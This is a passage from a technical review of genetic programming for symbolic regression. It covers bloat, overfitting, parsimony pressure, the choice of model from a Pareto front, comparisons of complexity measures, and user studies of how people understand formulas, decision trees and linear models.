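Liu and colleagues ran NSGA-II 30 times with 500 trees on Airfoil, a standard regression dataset. On average, one-node models made up more than 30% of the population throughout the run, and the search rarely found a model with more than 20 nodes.

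These copies would do less harm if their children were accurate. To check this, Liu and colleagues first ran ordinary genetic programming with various size limits to collect accurate models of different sizes. They then produced children from these models and counted how often a child was accurate enough to rank in the top 10% of the collection. Larger parents produced such children much more often, under both mutation and crossover. In crossover, only the size of the tree receiving the new subtree mattered, not the size of the donor. This makes sense because a one-node tree's only subtree is the whole tree, so replacing it leaves nothing of the parent for the child to build on.

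Their remedy gives each model size a quota within the population. The program records how often parents of each size produce a child more accurate than the population's median, and sets the quotas in proportion to those rates. Suppose a population of 1,000 contains only one-node and 15-node models. If one-node parents succeed 10% of the time and 15-node parents 40%, the quotas are 200 one-node models and 800 15-node models.

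Liu and colleagues compared this method with seven other algorithms on ten datasets, scoring each final front as a whole for accuracy and size. On training data, the quotas gave significantly better fronts in 64 of the 70 comparisons and a worse front in one. On test data, they were better in 50 and worse in one. But simply giving duplicates the lowest priority worked nearly as well. On test data, the quotas were better than that method on two datasets, worse on one and no different on seven.

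A population of tiny models will seldom overfit, but only because the models can't fit the data well. A small gap between training and test error is therefore not enough to show that parsimony pressure has worked.

### Choosing one model from the final front

Pareto selection ends with a set of models, and the rule for choosing one of them can matter as much as the search. Suppose the final front contains these four:

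| Nodes | Training R² |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.86 |
| 31 | 0.90 |

One rule is to choose the most accurate model, which here has 31 nodes. If the search worked perfectly, no smaller model reaches the same training accuracy. Another rule, which de França tested, is to choose the smallest model with at least 95% of the best accuracy. Here the threshold is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so this rule selects the 15-node model. Zhang and colleagues used a third rule for most of the methods they compared. It rescales error and size to run from 0 to 1 across the front, then selects the model with the lowest sum of the two. That is the 7-node model, with a sum of 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.48, compared with 0.13 + 0.43 = 0.56 for the 15-node model.

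On small datasets, the most accurate model can be a very bad choice. In de França's examples for one dataset, apparently from separate runs, the most accurate model on the front contained several sines of fourth powers and had a training R² of 0.87 but a test R² of −0.43. A model chosen by the 95% rule had a training R² of 0.74 and a test R² of 0.20. The penalty of 0.01 per node led to a much shorter formula, 201.08 − 1,061.77·tanh(1/x4), with a training R² of 0.64 and a test R² of 0.53.

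This pattern was much weaker across de França's whole experiment, which covered 122 datasets with ten runs on each. On the 18 smallest datasets, rules that favoured simpler models gave less variable results, but the differences in accuracy between the leading methods were not statistically significant.

A more direct way to choose is to test the models on the front against validation data that the search has not used. This leaves less data for the search, and if the program tests many models, one may do well by luck. In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues set aside a third of the training data for validation and tested every front in every generation on it. On a dataset of radar signals, the models they chose with this method and parsimony pressure averaged 7.5% error on the validation data but 11.0% on the test data. Choosing by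 description length needs no validation data, but it relies on assumptions about the noise.

### Early studies of size and overfitting

Early work generally supported parsimony pressure. In the mid-1990s, Iba and colleagues, and Zhang and Mühlenbein, reported good results from penalising size. Rosca's *Generality Versus Size in Genetic Programming* (1996) examined how the size of programs evolved to play Pac-Man related to their generality. Gagné and colleagues list all three among the studies that used parsimony pressure to improve performance on new cases.

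*Data Mining using Genetic Programming* (Cavaretta and Chellapilla, 1999) provides evidence against selecting for simplicity. In that study, a bias towards low complexity sometimes increased the error on new data.

Gagné and colleagues' own experiment, from 2006, found almost no effect in either direction. They evolved classifiers for six datasets, with 100 runs for each method. Their parsimony pressure was mild, since it used size only to break ties, but ties are common when fitness is a count of classification errors. These are the results for two of the datasets:

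| Method | Breast cancer: test error | Breast cancer: nodes | German credit: test error | German credit: nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.4% | 83.4 | 29.3% | 175.3 |
| Parsimony pressure | 3.5% | 22.0 | 29.1% | 141.8 |
| Parsimony pressure and validation data | 3.3% | 6.5 | 29.6% | 54.8 |

On all six datasets, combining parsimony pressure with validation data kept the average test error within one percentage point of the baseline. The smaller trees were easier to read and took less computing time, but parsimony pressure didn't eliminate overfitting. On the radar data, adding it changed the average training error from 4.1% to 4.2% and the test error from 10.5% to 10.1%, so most of the gap between them remained.

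Sara Silva, Leonardo Vanneschi and Mauro Castelli then studied bloat and overfitting as separate problems. Silva and Vanneschi had been working on operator equalisation, which controls bloat by accepting or rejecting new trees so that tree sizes in the population follow a chosen distribution. In 2010, Vanneschi and colleagues wrote that recent work had clearly shown that eliminating bloat does not necessarily eliminate overfitting, nor does eliminating overfitting necessarily eliminate bloat.

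They proposed a separate measure for each. The bloat measure compares the growth in average size since the start of the run with the improvement in average fitness:

bloat = (relative growth in size) / (relative fall in error).

If the average tree grows from 20 to 60 nodes (a 200% increase) while the average error falls from 10 to 5 (a 50% improvement), the bloat score is 200/50 = 4. The first generation has no bloat by definition.

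The overfitting measure scores the best model of each generation. The score is zero if the model does better on the test data than on the training data, or if its test error is the lowest so far. Otherwise, the score is the gap between the model's training and test errors minus the same gap for the model with the lowest test error so far. Suppose that earlier model had a training error of 4 and a test error of 5, and the latest has 2 and 7. The gap has grown from 1 to 5, so the score is 4. The result depends on how the analyst splits the data, a point made by de França and by Dabhi and Chaudhary.

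The bloat measure doesn't use test error and the overfitting measure doesn't use size, so the two need not agree. Useless code increases measured bloat without affecting measured overfitting. A search can also stay within a strict size limit and still overfit by adjusting constants or choosing functions that oscillate.

Vanneschi and colleagues saw this as an apparent contradiction of the minimum description length principle. It does contradict the common shorthand that smaller models generalise better. But the full principle also counts the bits needed to encode a model's constants and correct its errors, so it doesn't imply that a short tree will generalise well.

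### A theoretical result on consistency and bloat

Amil, Bredeche and colleagues (2009), in *A Statistical Learning Perspective of Genetic Programming*, also found that bloat and accuracy are not always linked. They studied yes/no classification as the amount of data grows without limit and assumed that the search always finds the program with the best score. A method is universally consistent if its true error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, whatever the source of the data.

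Minimising training error alone is not consistent, because the search could return a lookup table that fits every training example but is wrong on almost every new input.

Adding a suitable complexity penalty to the training error makes the method consistent, as does a size limit that rises slowly enough as the data accumulate. But with the limit alone, programs can bloat, growing even when a short one is already optimal. This happens, for example, when two labels are equally likely throughout some region of the input space. Every program is wrong half the time there, so extra code that memorises the training labels lowers the training error without raising the true error.

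Combining a limit with a penalty gives consistency without this kind of bloat. Amil and colleagues also prove that choosing the complexity level with validation data or cross-validation can't rule out such bloat. If no program of finite size is optimal, though, programs must keep growing to get closer to the best possible error.

One test of these ideas used an artificial problem with one input, where even the best possible classifier is wrong 30% of the time. The training sets had between 10 and 100 examples. Without a penalty, the trees bloated badly, even with a limit of 17 levels and a rule that the smaller tree wins ties. A moderate penalty brought the average error on new data close to 30%, and a stronger one also kept the trees small.

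The theory is less helpful for setting a penalty in practice. The one in their consistency theorem is

√(32 × V × ln(e·m) / m),

where m is the number of examples and V is the VC dimension of the class of programs. If V is 10 and there are 100 examples, the penalty is about 4.2, although an error rate can never exceed 1. It takes about 450,000 examples to bring it down to 0.1. Amil and colleagues used a much weaker penalty in their experiment and chose its strength by trial.

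### A comparison on 58 datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared structural and behavioural objectives within one system. They ran each method 30 times on each of 58 real datasets. Each run used 100 examples for training and the rest for testing, unless that left fewer than 100 for testing, in which case they split the data in half.

Each model predicts with a weighted sum of the outputs of up to ten evolved trees, with the weights fitted by linear regression. Every method selected for low cross-validation error, calculated by predicting each training example with weights fitted to the others. Standard genetic programming used only this objective. The other methods added a complexity objective and used NSGA-II's sorting procedure to select which models survived.

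The Jensen gap, which measures how far a model departs from a straight line between training examples, was compared with seven other methods. Size control minimised the total number of nodes. Three other methods each used one measure: Tikhonov regularization, Rademacher complexity, or the correlation between input and output distances. A fifth combined size with Tikhonov regularization, and a sixth used correlations between the model's errors and its inputs. The seventh minimised the error at blends of training examples, using the same blend of their measured outputs as the correct answer.

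The table shows the number of datasets on which each method had a significantly better or worse test R² than standard genetic programming and size control. The differences on the remaining datasets were not significant.

| Complexity objective | Better than standard | Worse than standard | Better than size control | Worse than size control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 36 | 5 | 29 | 2 |
| Error at blends | 33 | 7 | 26 | 6 |
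| Size | 23 | 9 | – | – |
| Distance correlation | 20 | 23 | 10 | 22 |
| Size with Tikhonov | 19 | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| Correlation of errors with inputs | 14 | 19 | 6 | 24 |
| Rademacher complexity | 13 | 31 | 6 | 36 |
| Tikhonov regularization | 9 | 27 | 1 | 30 |

Size control helped more often than it hurt, which is better than the early studies suggest. The Jensen gap helped considerably more often. But Tikhonov regularization, Rademacher complexity and distance correlation, which all depend on a model's outputs, did worse than size control on far more datasets than they did better. They also did worse than standard genetic programming more often than they did better. So measuring a model's behaviour instead of counting its nodes does not by itself make a complexity measure better.

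The reasons probably differ by measure. Tikhonov regularization, as used here, penalises large outputs, but a correct model has to produce them when the measured values are large. Rademacher complexity seems to have been too strict, since its models fitted the training data significantly worse than those from size control on 57 of the 58 datasets. Zhang and colleagues plot test scores for four datasets, and with distance correlation these scores sometimes fell slightly late in the run, which suggests that this objective was too weak to stop overfitting.

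Standard genetic programming had a higher training R² than the Jensen gap method on 56 datasets, so its poor test results are a clear case of overfitting. On hourly measurements of nitrogen dioxide in Oslo, for example, a standard model scored 0.82 on the training data and 0.36 on the test data. A model from the Jensen gap method still overfitted, but less, scoring 0.74 on the training data and 0.46 on the test data.

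In Zhang and colleagues' table, size control fitted the training data better than the method it was compared with on 30 datasets and worse on 21. These results more often contradict than support their suggestion that size control was too strict and fitted the training data less well. On many datasets, size control seems to have allowed more overfitting.

The Jensen gap also reduced the median model size from 55.25 nodes with standard genetic programming to 20, although it doesn't count nodes. Small size alone can't explain the better predictions, because the method based on correlations between errors and inputs produced models of similar size but predicted worse than the Jensen gap on 43 datasets and better on only four.

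This accuracy took more computing time, mainly because the program has to evaluate each model on ten sets of blends. Runs averaged 1,041 seconds with the Jensen gap and 250 with size control. When every method had 1,000 seconds, the Jensen gap's lead over size control grew, with wins on 34 datasets and losses on four. Zhang and colleagues also tried stopping the calculation for a model once its score was worse than the best so far. This cut the average time from 1,058 to 381 seconds and kept most of the advantage over size control, with 29 wins and four losses.

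### How fair was the comparison?

Unlike its rivals, the winning method estimated how noisy each dataset was and gave the Jensen gap ten times as much weight in the final choice of model if the data seemed noisy. This adjustment improved the test results on 12 datasets and worsened them on one. It can't easily explain the whole lead over size control, because taking away 12 of the 29 wins would still leave 17. The check that discards misleading blends helped less, improving results on six datasets and worsening them on two.

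The rule for choosing the final model may matter more. Six of the seven rivals chose the model with the lowest sum of rescaled error and complexity, a rule that picked the 7-node model over more accurate ones in the example above. The Jensen gap method added the error and the weighted gap without rescaling them, and the method based on blends picked the model with the lowest error at the blends. Only these two methods beat size control overall, so their success could come partly from how they chose from the front. Size control used the same rule as Tikhonov regularization, Rademacher complexity and distance correlation, so its wins over those measures are more convincing than its losses to the Jensen gap.

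Zhang and colleagues also compared the Jensen gap with the finite difference, which penalises changes in output when noise is added to the inputs. The Jensen gap performed better on 15 datasets and worse on five. However, the noise for the finite difference had a standard deviation of 0.5, which was probably a poor setting, because in a separate test 0.1 worked better than 0.25 on 30 datasets and worse on five.

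The results may not apply to larger datasets, because with only 100 training examples there is a lot of overfitting to prevent. Operon, a well-known genetic programming system, did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' wider comparison of learning methods but ranked first in de França's, where most datasets had more training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test on 36 datasets, using 80% of the data for training but adding noise to the training outputs. The Jensen gap did better than size control on 24 datasets and worse on three. So its advantage isn't limited to 100 examples, but the added noise again made overfitting likely.

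It is also unclear how far the results apply to single formulas. Several small trees can complement one another in a weighted sum, so size control can keep each tree short with little loss of accuracy. A single tree has to represent the whole relationship, so a size penalty might reduce its accuracy more.

Finally, the system prevented some of the worst failures even without a complexity objective. It replaced division with a/√(1 + b²), which can't divide by zero, and limited every prediction to the range of outputs in the training data. Small formulas with extreme outputs were the main problem in Vladislavleva's experiments, and these safeguards would have hidden most of them. Without the safeguards, size control might look worse, and so might the Jensen gap, which tests models only between existing examples.

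## Which kind of simplicity helps people understand a model?

Someone who understands a formula may be able to read and restate it, calculate its output for a given case, or predict how the output will change when one input changes. These abilities don't always go together. The formula sin(1,000·x) has four nodes, and anyone who knows what a sine is can read it. But finding its output at x = 0.37 takes a calculator, and raising x by only 0.003 moves the sine through almost half a cycle. A weighted sum of ten inputs has 39 nodes and is tedious to read and calculate, but raising any input by one changes the output by that input's weight.

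Structural complexity should therefore matter most when people read a model or calculate its output, and behavioural complexity when they predict how that output will change. Studies of human readers have tested parts of this.

### A score fitted to people's answers

Many systems weight symbols according to convention or their designers' judgement. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used a survey instead. They recruited 334 people through universities, Reddit and Twitter, and asked each person eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. The formulas had up to four variables and used arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines.

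Four of the questions tested whether people could work out a formula's output. One used (5·x1 + 1)/cos(x2 − 3.14) with x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the right option was −41. The other four asked how the output behaves as one variable moves through an interval. For 5·√sin(x − 3.14) with x between −1 and 1, the right answer was that the output is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative when x is positive.

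Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structural counts, then multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A group with 80% correct answers and an average confidence of 3 would get 0.8 × 2/3, or 53%. They fitted a linear formula to the 73 groups that had at least ten answers:

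score = 79.1 − 0.2·ℓ − 0.5·n₁ − 3.4·n₂ − 4.5·n₃.

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n₁ the number of operations, n₂ the number of non-arithmetic operations (such as sines), and n₃ the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on another. A higher score means a more interpretable formula. These two formulas have the same number of nodes:

| | x1·x2 + x3 | sin(cos(x1 + x2)) |
|---|---|---|
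| Nodes | 5 | 5 |
| Operations | 2 | 3 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 0 | 2 |
| Non-arithmetic operations in direct succession | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 77.1 | 65.3 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the sine and cosine. Length lowers the score so little that a sum of 16 variables, with 31 nodes, scores 65.4, about the same as the five-node formula on the right. The survey's formulas had at most four variables, so the score for this sum is an extrapolation. The score also reflects correct answers and confidence but not time, and many people could add 16 numbers correctly but would need a while to do it.

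The fitted formula explains about half of the variation between groups. Virgolin and colleagues combined the two kinds of question, so we can't tell from the formula whether nested functions make outputs harder to calculate, changes harder to foresee, or both. Although the formula is based on human answers, it measures only structure, so sin(αx) scores 73.9 whether α is 1 or 1,000. The survey's questions about behaviour would probably not have separated these two functions either, since both are bounded and always defined.

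Virgolin and colleagues then evolved formulas for 13 datasets, selecting for accuracy and either this score or small size. Near the accurate end of the front, selecting for the score gave significantly lower test error than selecting for size on nine datasets. On the industrial distillation data that Vladislavleva also used, formulas selected for the score typically had nine nodes, compared with six for those selected for size. The longer formulas lost only 3.8 points on the human score, while the shorter ones lost 8.4. A nine-node formula loses exactly 3.8 points if it contains only arithmetic.

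Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the score improved accuracy by keeping the population more diverse. They judged the evolved formulas by eye and found them "arguably" more interpretable, but didn't test them with new readers.

### Learning what one person prefers

In a follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) let individual users influence the search while it ran. The program repeatedly displayed two evolving formulas, and the user clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A small neural network learned from these clicks to score formulas, and evolution selected for both accuracy and a good score.

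The network used the four counts from the 2020 survey, plus the numbers of constants and distinct variables. Because a session lasted only ten minutes, the program's questions focused on formulas whose scores were especially uncertain. It estimated uncertainty by scoring each formula ten times with random parts of the network switched off.

Sixty-one engineering students used the system on data about Boston house prices, German credit applications or both. They then compared formulas from their own sessions with equally accurate ones evolved using the 2020 score or size, without knowing which were which.

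Among the more complex formulas for the Boston data, the students preferred the personalised ones to those evolved for small size by about 20 percentage points, and to those evolved for the 2020 score by almost 15. On the credit data, they preferred the personalised formulas to those evolved for the 2020 score by about 10 points, but preferred those evolved for small size to the personalised ones by about 7. Linear formulas already predicted credit approval fairly well, so minimising size seems to have been enough. Among simpler formulas, the choice of measure made little difference on either dataset.

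The students' preferences were also fairly similar. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the average for random rankings, the rankings learned from two students differed by about 0.13. The students' rankings differed from those based on the 2020 score by about 0.20 and from those based on size by about 0.25. A few pairs disagreed much more, but most of the benefit of asking people might come from learning a shared preference.

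This experiment measured preference, not understanding. The students didn't have to predict any outputs, and they didn't know what the variables meant. The interface also showed each formula's size, which may have encouraged them to choose the shorter one.

One of the most "interpretable" formulas that evolved for the Boston data was (x12/−2.75)·(−0.25), which equals x12/11. The program didn't simplify formulas before displaying them, partly because the network's counts would no longer have matched what the user saw.

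### Comparing eight structural measures

In *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming* (2023), Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues compared eight measures on six datasets, with 30 runs for each set-up. They selected for low error along with one of the measures. They also tried combining size with the number of distinct inputs, and using the four counts in the 2020 score as separate objectives.

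For each dataset, they examined the formula with the lowest training error from each set-up and chose the one or two most interpretable. The table shows how often they chose a formula from each set-up, and the set-up's average test error on two of the datasets.

| Measure besides error | Test error, Boston | Test error, Airfoil | Datasets where judged most interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0 |
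| Depth | 12.6 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Size | 13.0 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Expressional complexity | 11.7 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Distinct inputs | 12.1 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Operations | 12.6 | 13.4 | 3 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 221.1 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Successive non-arithmetic operations | 13.8 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 2020 score | 13.6 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Size and distinct inputs | 12.9 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Four counts from the 2020 score, separately | 12.5 | 6.7 | 4 |

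Keeping the four counts separate worked better than summing them with the fitted weights. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues can't tell whether this is because separate objectives preserve more varied formulas or because the weights need improvement. Minimising only non-arithmetic operations, which carry the largest penalties in the 2020 score, produced formulas too big to analyse. Sines may make a formula harder to read than additions do, but a formula with no length limit can still contain hundreds of additions.

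Some of the "simple" formulas contained no input variables. This happened on Airfoil when the search selected for size, expressional complexity, or size and distinct inputs together, and under some set-ups on two datasets about heating and cooling buildings. Such a formula gives the same prediction for every case. It is easy to read, calculate and anticipate, but it doesn't help people understand how the inputs relate to the output.

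The accuracy figures are also poor. Always predicting the average target value would give an error of about 9.2 on Boston and 6.9 on Airfoil. Every average error on Boston is higher than that, although a few very bad runs may be responsible. On Airfoil, the target values average about 125, but the program could use only constants between −1 and 1, so it may have been hard for small formulas to produce values near 125. Virgolin and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling each formula's output to fit the data before measuring its error.

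Brotto Rebuli and colleagues judged interpretability themselves. They considered each formula's structure, its training error, and whether it used inputs that often appeared in other good formulas. These criteria are sensible, but they mix readability with accuracy, and other readers might have chosen differently.

In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) had already called for user studies to check whether such measures work as intended. They also urged researchers to search for accurate models among small ones, since several methods in the SRBench benchmark produced models averaging more than 100 components, which they consider too large to interpret. But they don't regard size as an adequate objective. In their clinical projects, they needed several sessions with users to work out what those users wanted from a model.

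Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, say the main purpose of simplifying evolved models is to make them more explainable. But most of the methods they reviewed measure complexity by counting nodes, which does not directly measure how explainable a model is.

### Decision trees and rules

Experiments with decision trees have tested understanding more directly. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, mostly students and data-mining researchers, up to 98 questions about trees that classify animals. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and some of their nodes split three or four ways.

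People correctly predicted how the tree would classify a given animal 97.6% of the time, but scored 87.7% when they had to say which of an animal's characteristics would need to change for the tree to put it in a different class. The hardest task, which involved searching much more of the tree, was finding an unusual property of a class, such as some birds being unable to fly. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students 64%.

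The respondents also rated how hard 11 trees were to understand. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. Leaf and node counts could rank these trees differently because some tests had more than two outcomes. With only 11 small trees, the exact correlations are uncertain and may not hold for large trees.

When people used a tree to answer a specific question, the depth of the answer mattered more than the size of the whole tree. In the classification task, Piltaver and colleagues made 18 comparisons between questions with answers at different depths. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of them and seemed significantly harder in 16. A large tree can therefore be easy to use if the answers for common cases are near the top.

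In another part of the survey, people compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one tree is much more comprehensible and 0 means no difference:

| Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Drawn as a diagram instead of plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves instead of 10 | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names instead of meaningless ones | 1.54 |
| Ordered layout instead of a random one | 0.56 |
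| Different depths (2 and 4) with the same number of leaves | 0.15 |

By these ratings, giving the variables and classes meaningful names helps almost as much as removing more than half the leaves, a benefit that counting nodes or leaves doesn't measure.

A model's format also affects how well people understand it. Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Their participants classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. They were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables. They were all business students with no experience of any of the formats, so trees might do better among people who use them regularly.

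People may also find a longer model more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), by Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues, reports five crowdsourcing experiments in which people compared the plausibility of two rules, typically a shorter and a longer one. Participants showed no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some domains they weakly preferred longer ones.

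This is compatible with Piltaver and colleagues' results, because plausibility is different from comprehension. An extra condition can make a rule sound better supported, even if the reader takes longer to apply it. It can also make people overconfident. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their results to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. People may therefore say they like one model but do better with another when tested.

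### Small linear models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separated the effects of a model's appearance from those of its predictions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some people could see its weights while others saw only its predictions. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, and everyone saw all eight inputs for each apartment.

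In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model were worst, behind even the people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. Measures of curvature can't explain the difference because both models are flat surfaces. The number of inputs and the amount of information on the screen determined how well people could predict the output.

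Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. For typical apartments, people followed the clear two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the two-input model more closely.

People even corrected one kind of error less when they could see the model's weights. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. In their last experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between clear and hidden models essentially disappeared.

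These participants were members of the public doing a short task, and an estate agent might have noticed the problem without the note. But the experiments show why a short, readable formula is not automatically safer, since participants could see the weight on bathrooms and still didn't question the prediction.

### Measuring the behaviour people need to foresee

A behavioural measure can describe how easy a model's effects are to summarise, even when its internal structure is unreadable. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, split a model's output into its average, a separate curve for each input, and whatever is left over:

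f(x1, x2, …) = average + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + interactions.

They propose three measures based on this:

- Features used: the program replaces an input's values with others from the data and checks whether any prediction changes. Adding x2 − x2 to a formula therefore doesn't raise the count.
- Interaction strength: the share of the variation in the output that the average and the separate curves fail to reproduce.
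- Main effect complexity: the number of coefficients needed to imitate each input's curve with straight segments, leaving out at most 5% of its variation. A straight line needs one and a V shape needs three. The result is an average over the inputs, with more weight on those that affect the output more.

Interactions make changes hard to foresee because the effect of one input depends on another. In the formula x1·x2, with both inputs spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1, raising x1 raises the output when x2 is positive and lowers it when x2 is negative. The average effect is zero, so both separate curves are flat and the interaction strength is 1, even though the formula has only three nodes. If both inputs run from 0 to 1 instead, raising x1 never lowers the output. The separate curves then capture six-sevenths of the variation, and the interaction strength falls to about 0.14.

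Molnar and colleagues calculated these measures for several kinds of model on four datasets. These are some of their results for predictions about abalone, a type of shellfish:

| Model | Features used | Main effect complexity | Interaction strength | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree of depth 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 6.7 |
| Linear regression | 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Support vector machine | 8 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 4.6 |
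| Random forest | 8 | 1.7 | 0.30 | 4.6 |

The support vector machine's formula is hard to read, but its behaviour is close to a sum of eight straight-line effects, so a person could learn roughly what it does from eight slopes. The random forest is equally accurate but harder to summarise.

The decision tree has the highest main effect complexity because its output changes in steps, which straight segments approximate poorly. Yet it uses only one input and has at most four leaves, so a person could read it in seconds. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture this kind of structural simplicity, and they didn't test the measures on people.

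*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses simpler counts: the number of inputs a model uses, the number of pairs that interact, and the number of inputs with non-monotone effects, meaning that raising the input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. A monotone effect is easy to state, for example "more of this input never lowers the prediction". But the third count treats all non-monotone effects alike. For x between −1 and 1, x² and sin(1,000·x) each have one non-monotone input, although the output of x² is far easier to predict.

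The closest thing to a human test of behavioural simplicity used neural networks. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) describes a training method that makes a network's behaviour around each case easier to explain accurately. In a user study, people needed an average of 8.00 steps to complete a task with such a network, compared with 11.45 with an ordinary one. They also reported that its explanations better matched how they expected the model to change.

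This supports the idea that regular behaviour helps people foresee changes. But the participants worked from explanations of individual predictions, so the result doesn't show that a smoother evolved formula would be easier to understand by reading it. A few rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because some people clicked at random, and these rounds could have affected the averages.

### Short formulas with obscure ingredients

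A formula can't be clearer than the quantities in it, but neither structural nor behavioural measures account for how clear those quantities are. One of the shortest formulas from the 2021 experiment with students, x10 − x11, predicts Boston house prices with three nodes. Its output is a flat surface with no interactions, so it rates as simple on nearly every measure of either kind.

In the dataset's usual column order, x10 is the number of pupils per teacher and x11 is 1,000·(B − 0.63)², where B is the proportion of Black residents. x11 is therefore the same for a town where B is 53% as for one where it is 73%. Readers will misunderstand the formula if they take x11 for a simple proportion, and may decide not to use the formula at all if they know how x11 is defined. The node count also leaves out the squaring, because whoever prepared the data had already done it.

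The subtraction is hard to interpret too. The program rescaled each input to show how far it lies from its average, so the formula can subtract a race variable from a pupil–teacher ratio, but the result has no obvious meaning. The formula also explains only about a quarter of the variation in prices.

Readers of a short formula may also assume that the inputs it leaves out don't matter. In Brotto Rebuli and colleagues' results for the Boston data, nearly all the best formulas used only the input labelled f5, but the one evolved for low expressional complexity used only f10. A reader who saw just one of these formulas could draw the wrong conclusion about which inputs are useful. Comparing several equally accurate formulas would reveal the difference, but would take more reading.

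Virgolin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the learned score should account for which domain-specific quantities and functions a formula contains, and that domain experts should judge the formulas. A doctor might accept a long formula built from familiar clinical ratios and reject a shorter one that adds a patient's age to their blood pressure.
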